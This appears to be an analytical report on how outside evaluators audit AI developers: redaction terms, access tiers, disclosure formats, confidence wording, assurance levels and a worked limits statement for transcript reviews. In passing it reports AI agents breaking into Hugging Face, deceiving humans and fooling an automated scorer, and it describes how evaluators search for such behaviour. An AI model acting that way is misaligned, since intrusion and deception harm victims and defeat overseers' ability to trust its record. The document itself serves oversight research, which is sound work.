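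The developer could redact any non-public information in both the August and the November work. The results probably differed so much because the subjects were different. An account of what the agents did to Hugging Face is of little use for building a better model, whereas an explanation of why Anthropic's research has accelerated would also show others how to accelerate theirs. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Redaction therefore removes evidence selectively, since Anthropic had more reason to withhold evidence that better explained the acceleration.

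Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

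The argument about risk is serious, since a report meant to reduce a danger should not add to it. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell whether a competitor would have learned anything new. Even if McCandlish is right that the evidence should not be published, his argument does not rule out showing it to a few more outsiders who would keep it confidential.

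An evaluator's access to private evidence can still benefit readers who cannot see it. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, as KSL reports, said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, since Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two.

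### Employee-level access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had received access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, including company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions.

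Anthropic employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague, but the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The architecture could matter for some safety questions, such as how much a model can reason without writing anything down. On such a question, METR would have to say that it had not seen the evidence, and changing the publication terms would not help.

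Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. These terms are better for readers than a right to redact any non-public information. A redaction summary statement shows readers that something important is missing. If the evaluator can also call a redaction unjustified, the developer has a reason not to redact too much.

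McCandlish described the acceleration assessment as separate from the new arrangement, so the November redactions did not test these terms. How much the new terms would have changed depends on what the categories include. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. If the categories include both, they could cover much of the evidence about acceleration.

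Other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA describes three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. If an evaluator in the lowest tier publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing of interest or Anthropic withheld approval. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds the employee-like access.

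Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

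Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds better for where the evaluators work than for their authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and are not chosen by the bank, whereas Anthropic chooses its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial part more clearly than the operational part.

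### Second reviewers and delayed release

A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making the evidence public. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and each evaluator reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. One favourable verdict raises her confidence to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But evaluators who have similar training and talk to the same company researchers may make the same mistakes. If the second evaluator's verdict automatically matches the first's half the time and is independent otherwise, two favourable verdicts raise her confidence to only about 86%. She would therefore learn more from a second evaluator who had a different background and wrote down a verdict before seeing METR's.

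McCandlish had the same evidence and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker support than an outsider's would be, partly because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating.

Another outsider could also judge whether the redactions were justified. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports. After reading the full version of a report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. When METR publishes a redacted report of its own, someone else would have to check the redactions.

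Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, when it could have described it more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude, but this suggests that even a quick second reading can identify excessive redactions.

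Anthropic could agree to release redacted evidence on a fixed date unless an outsider confirmed that releasing it would still be dangerous. A training method that gives the company an advantage in November may be common knowledge a year later. The release would come too late to help anyone decide what to do now, but it would show whether METR had interpreted the evidence well, and readers could then judge how far to trust its next redacted report. Evaluators and developers who expected this check would also have a reason to be careful from the start. The most sensitive material might need a long delay, because a method that the leading companies have abandoned could still help a slower competitor catch up.

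## How to report the limits of the evidence

An evaluator who cannot publish her transcripts can usually say how many she had, who chose them and how long people spent reading them. Readers need these facts to judge a finding, and most of them reveal little about how a model works. Since 2025, several groups have proposed standard formats for reporting them. Most of these formats are designed for benchmark scores, so an evaluator reporting what an agent did has to add some fields.

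### What the formats require

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead readers who don't know the circumstances behind it. Their template covers six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them (which the card calls "integrity"), and who reviewed their work. They say auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card has a place for obsolescence criteria, meaning changes after which the findings no longer apply, such as substantial further training of the model.

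*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should publish about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If people graded the answers, the developer should report how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the developer should report whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. The developer should also name the results that would prove its conclusions wrong, mention notable disagreements over interpretation, and state how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

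*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that briefly summarises one model's results. The card links each score to a benchmark, a metric and a prompting method, and has a section for risk assessments by outsiders. Developers should also publish a procedure for challenging a claim, with a named team and deadlines for its replies. The card includes little about the records behind a score.

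*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results and marks what is missing from them. The paper's framework, based on a review of 52 papers, includes run logging. For agent benchmarks, the software checks whether a result is reported with basic settings, the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

Official guidance has also concentrated on benchmarks so far. In January 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft of NIST AI 800-2. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers both models and agents, but only in automated benchmark tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large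 Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft and advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. But it leaves out the interpretation of results, most of the special problems of testing agents, and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluator reporting on an incident like those of 2026 needs help with all of these. A broader Canadian guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose confidence intervals, conflicts of interest and how far people checked automated measures.

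The most useful official advice for agent evaluations, from CAISI's work on cheating, is to share transcripts. The public repository for SWE-bench holds transcripts of the runs behind its leaderboard, so when someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders could check how far this had affected the scores. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they did not. Evaluators who cannot share everything could publish transcripts from a representative subset of tasks. Failing that, CAISI suggests that they describe how they configured the runs and reviewed the transcripts.

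| Format | Coverage of the logs | Review method | Reviewers' time | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, as a resource | When findings expire or need repeating |
| STREAM | No | Yes, including checks on graders | Time to interpret results before deployment | No |
| EvalCards | No | Metrics and prompts only | No | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Run logging, but not the share recorded | Scoring and validation | Not listed | Whether a model or benchmark is still maintained |
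| CAISI's advice on transcripts | No | Yes | No | No |

A developer could complete any of these formats even if half of its transcripts were missing. This is less of a problem for a multiple-choice benchmark, because the scorer cannot grade an answer it never received. For a claim about what agents did over thousands of steps, the evaluator also needs to report what share of the transcripts the evidence covers, and the dates of the behaviour and the review.

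### How well published reports comply

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Seven reports contained minimal accounts of access and resources, and three contained minimal accounts of selection and payment. No report included obsolescence criteria.

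These scores measure disclosure only. A report earns full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. The sample is also too old to describe current practice. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack would probably score much higher, since it states METR's access, its compensation and the days it spent at OpenAI. But developers had little outside pressure to include such details. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, and only two required or recommended reporting the auditors' access and resources.

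Ghosh and colleagues analysed a far larger collection of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. No result on an agent benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In 180 cases, a model's developer and an outsider had both reported its results on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

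For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of these differences, but if nobody publishes the settings, readers can hardly tell.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the software looks for, but this figure probably understates how much the original papers document. The software takes its descriptions of benchmarks from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the rest, a field could be empty even if the benchmark's designers had answered the question in their paper. The collection's figures are therefore a better measure of what a reader can find in one place than of what evaluators wrote down.

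Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for individual models from published information, but did not survey compliance on this scale. Their cards for OLMo 2 and Qwen3-4B have no outside risk assessment, and the Qwen card also has no safety results.

### Confidence language from other fields

Formats specify which facts evaluators should include, but readers also need a conclusion in words, and people can interpret the same words differently. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

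American intelligence agencies now attach ranges to such words. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Analysts rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, according to the quality of their sources and reasoning. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times, for example, can have high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. The agencies' rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake one for the other.

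This distinction would have helped Anthropic in July. It could reasonably have called its explanation of the incidents likely while stating low confidence in it, because its only evidence of motive was the model's own statements. Readers would then have known that the explanation might change once someone ran an experiment.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) applies a similar rule to audits of AI on personal devices. Each record has separate fields for the strength of the evidence and the outcome of the test. If a document supports some parts of a claim better than others, the auditor grades each part separately instead of giving the whole claim an average grade. An evaluator could report high confidence that an agent uploaded a file and low confidence about why.

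Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance if an effect is very large, and they must give a reason for every change.

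Each of GRADE's five reasons has a close parallel in transcript review:

- Risk of bias: the developer chose the transcripts, or the AI reviewer tends to accept the agents' excuses.
- Inconsistency: two searches of the same transcripts give different answers.
- Indirectness: the runs took place in a test, and the claim concerns everyday use.
- Imprecision: the evaluator read only 30 transcripts.
- Unpublished results: the developer redacted the evidence that pointed the other way.

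Resampling experiments could start with a high rating for claims about causes, and a model's account of its own motives could start with a low one. If reviewers list each downgrade, a reader who thinks one is unjustified can remove it and see what rating remains. Two reviewers may still disagree about how serious a fault is, and the rating system is of little use where one genuine record settles the question.

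Financial auditors report missing evidence according to how much of the accounts it could affect. If an auditor can't get enough evidence about one important item, such as the stock in a flooded warehouse, but the rest of the accounts are sound, she gives a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that item. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts much more widely, she issues a disclaimer of opinion, which says that she could not form a view. She gives an adverse opinion when she has enough evidence to call the accounts misleading.

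A disclaimer would let AI evaluators report publicly that they could not reach a conclusion. If a developer supplied a hand-picked 30% of its transcripts, the evaluator could confirm any incidents in them but should disclaim an opinion on how common such incidents were. METR's findings on coordination in the Hugging Face case are closer to a qualified opinion, with an exception for agents that used channels other than the main message board. The analogy is imperfect because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as sufficient evidence, while AI evaluators do not yet have such standards for transcripts.

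In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) suggest that auditors of safety benchmarks may call a result "confirmatory" only if the audit passes six checks. When they applied this rule to their own study of two models and five benchmarks, no result qualified. They deserve credit for publishing that, but the rule cannot yet separate good evidence from bad because nothing has passed it.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

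An audit opinion also depends on a known standard of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how thorough an audit was. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information and an assessment of the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

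Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. METR's November review of Anthropic's July models shows why this would be useful. METR named the models it had assessed, but a reader in November could easily have applied its verdict to newer ones. A finding that lapsed when a more capable model came into use would have prevented that mistake.

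METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably rank low on this scale, because METR depended on OpenAI to select the transcripts and to attest that they were unredacted. But the claim that agents broke into Hugging Face hardly depends on OpenAI's word, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion first. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much weaker. If readers applied one level to the whole report, they would trust the claim about the break-in too little or the claim about deception too much.

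*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by combining three separate ratings, and it measures how much the combined grade leaves out. In a simulation, the grade accounted for 77% of the variation in how well audits protected against the worst case, but two audits with the same grade could differ by as much as 51.6 points. The paper therefore recommends publishing the three ratings and using the grade only as a summary. Both figures depend on the paper's model of auditing, which the paper says ranks some arrangements in the wrong order.

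A rating system can also discourage developers from hiding weaknesses. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), auditors rate each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the lowest stage rating determines the overall rating. A stage gets a 1 if the auditors lacked the access to rate even one part of it, and a 2 if they had full access and gave some part the lowest mark. A developer therefore cannot improve its rating by keeping auditors away from a weak spot. A rating of 1 works much like a disclaimer of opinion, so it is not proof that the system is unsafe.

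None of these levels measures how well the reviewers understood what they read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that no earlier proposal would audit the understanding of the people involved. METR did acknowledge that it understood the Hugging Face attack less well than simpler incidents, and other evaluators could easily add a similar sentence to their reports.

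### A worked limits statement

Suppose an evaluator wants to publish the sentence "No agent tried to deceive humans." The sentence doesn't define deception or specify a time period, and it covers runs that may have gone unrecorded. The table applies the ideas above to an invented test in which a customer-service agent held 2,000 conversations with paid testers. All values in the middle column are also invented.

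| Field | Entry (invented) | If the evaluator cannot fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | No agent told a tester something that its own reasoning showed it knew to be false | Name what the search looked for and drop the word "deceive" |
| Searched set | All 1,900 surviving transcripts, from one version of the agent | Change "no agent" to "none of the transcripts we examined" |
| Coverage | 1,900 of 2,000 runs (95%); the rest crashed and left no transcript | Drop any rate or limit for the test as a whole |
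| Integrity checks | 200 random tool calls all matched a server log that the agent could not reach | Change "the agents did not" to "the transcripts do not show that the agents did" |
| Share read by people | All 35 flagged transcripts and 60 random others (5% of the set) | Report 35 unchecked flags and make no claim that lies were absent |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 planted lies (80%, interval 66% to 90%) | Say that the number of missed cases is unknown |
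| Dates | Conversations 2–6 March; review 20–31 March, 120 hours of staff time | Make no claim about the current version, and call the review preliminary |
| Access and redactions | Evaluator copied the transcripts herself, with the chain of thought; developer removed only testers' names | Add "in the material the developer supplied"; without the reasoning, make no claim about what the agent knew |
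| Confidence | Moderate, because the planted lies may be easier to spot than real ones | Change "shows" to "suggests" |
| What would change it | A knowing lie in any tester's own copy of a conversation, or a detection rate below 50% in a new test | Present the claim as an opinion |

The exact claim is narrower than the original sentence. It excludes half-truths, lies where the agent's reasoning did not show that it knew better, and attempts to fool an automated scorer, like those in the Hugging Face case. A reader who cares about these behaviours can see from the claim that the evaluator did not look for them.

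At the lower end of the interval, the search catches 66% of lies. If three transcripts contained lies and the search caught each one independently at that rate, it would miss all three about 4% of the time. If only two did, it would miss both about 12% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say that the search probably overlooked no more than two transcripts. But the 100 lost runs could all have contained lies, so the upper limit for the whole test is 102 runs, or about 5%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the lost runs, so she would reduce it far more by recovering those conversations from the testers than by improving her search.

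The human reading alone could not have supported such a tight limit. Finding no lies in 60 random transcripts is compatible with lies in about 5% of all transcripts. The integrity check has a similar weakness. It found no mismatches in 200 random tool calls, so the share of false entries is probably below 1.5%, but it would almost certainly have missed an agent that falsified one call out of thousands.

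With these values, the evaluator could write:

> We found no case in which an agent told a tester something its own reasoning showed it knew to be false. The finding covers 1,900 of the 2,000 conversations held between 2 and 6 March. We have no transcripts for the other 100 and draw no conclusion about them. Our search caught 40 of 50 planted lies, so it is unlikely to have missed more than two transcripts with lies of the same kinds. Our confidence in the finding is moderate, mainly because we could test the search only on lies we had thought of.

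The statement has 95 words, about 16 times as many as the original claim. The other entries can go in a table below it. If the evaluator had not measured coverage, integrity or the detection rate, and the developer had chosen the transcripts, she could make only a much weaker statement: "In the transcripts the developer gave us, we found no knowing lie to a tester, but we do not know how many our search would have missed." That sentence could still be worth publishing, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that the agent was safe to release.

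METR could fill in most of these fields for its finding that the Hugging Face agents rarely tried to deceive humans. It published the size of the collection, its tracing test, the dates and the terms of access. It had no detection rate for deception, and no exact figure for the share of the text that people had read. METR disclosed much of this, but the details are spread across the main text, the notes and an appendix on methods. A single table for each important claim would let readers see the gaps in one place.

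### Objections to stating limits

Some readers will expect statements of limitations to become boilerplate. The survey by Staufer and colleagues gives this view some support, since 18 of the 20 reports discussed limitations but 10 of those 18 did so only minimally. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and ISED warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. Ghosh and colleagues say that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

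Evaluators can avoid much of this by reporting measurements, such as "the reviewer missed 10 of 50 planted lies", instead of general caveats. Evaluation Cards reduces the work of reporting by filling in fields automatically and showing readers which ones are blank. Automatic filling works for settings such as the length limit on a model's answers, but someone has to measure a detection rate before it can be reported.

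Reporting numbers can become a formality if nobody checks them. An evaluator under pressure could plant 50 obvious lies and report a detection rate of 98%. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors. Until something like it exists, evaluators could at least publish a few of the planted cases so that readers can judge how hard they were to detect.

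Stating limits can also give critics a reason to dismiss sound findings. A company embarrassed by a report could quote "moderate confidence" and leave out the rest. Evaluators cannot entirely prevent this, but they can make it harder by attaching each limit to the claim it affects. For instance, gaps in METR's records weaken its estimates of how common a behaviour was, but not its finding that agents broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators should therefore say which findings would hold even if the missing evidence were as unfavourable as possible.

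Leaving limits out can do more damage later. Anthropic corrected its confident July explanation about six weeks later, which gave readers a reason to doubt the company's other statements about the same incidents. In a more serious example from McCaslin and colleagues, the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while patients faced a higher risk of heart disease. If an evaluator states a limit herself, critics who raise it are repeating what readers already know and can't accuse her of concealing it.

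The objection about time is harder to answer. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes effort from auditors who are often short of resources, especially in small organisations and urgent evaluations. One expert they interviewed pointed out that even the time spent on an evaluation is hard to measure when the work is chaotic. While auditors fill in a table after an incident, victims may not know that someone has their passwords.

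Most of the fields take minutes to fill in, because the evaluator already knows which transcripts she searched, who chose them and when the review took place. The detection rate and the integrity checks take longer. At the price AISI paid in its transcript study, running an AI reviewer on 50 planted cases might cost less than £20. Writing the cases is the larger expense, because at 15 minutes each they would take one person about a day and a half. That is too long to hold back a warning to victims, but short compared with the roughly six weeks METR took to publish its findings on the Hugging Face attack.

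An evaluator who is short of time can write "not measured" and publish. She then words her claim more weakly, as in the table, and can fill the gap in a later version. In July, for example, Anthropic could have listed "the model's own statements only" as the evidence for its explanation without delaying its warning to the affected organisations.

More checking is not always worth the delay. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an analysis of two successive checks, in which the second misses the same kinds of errors as the first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and the first check stops eight of them. It passes two false claims and 990 true ones, so about 0.20% of the claims that pass are false. If the second check misses the same two and wrongly holds back 90 true claims, that share rises to about 0.22%. An evaluator with one day left before publication would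 do better to measure how much her existing search misses than to run a second one like it.
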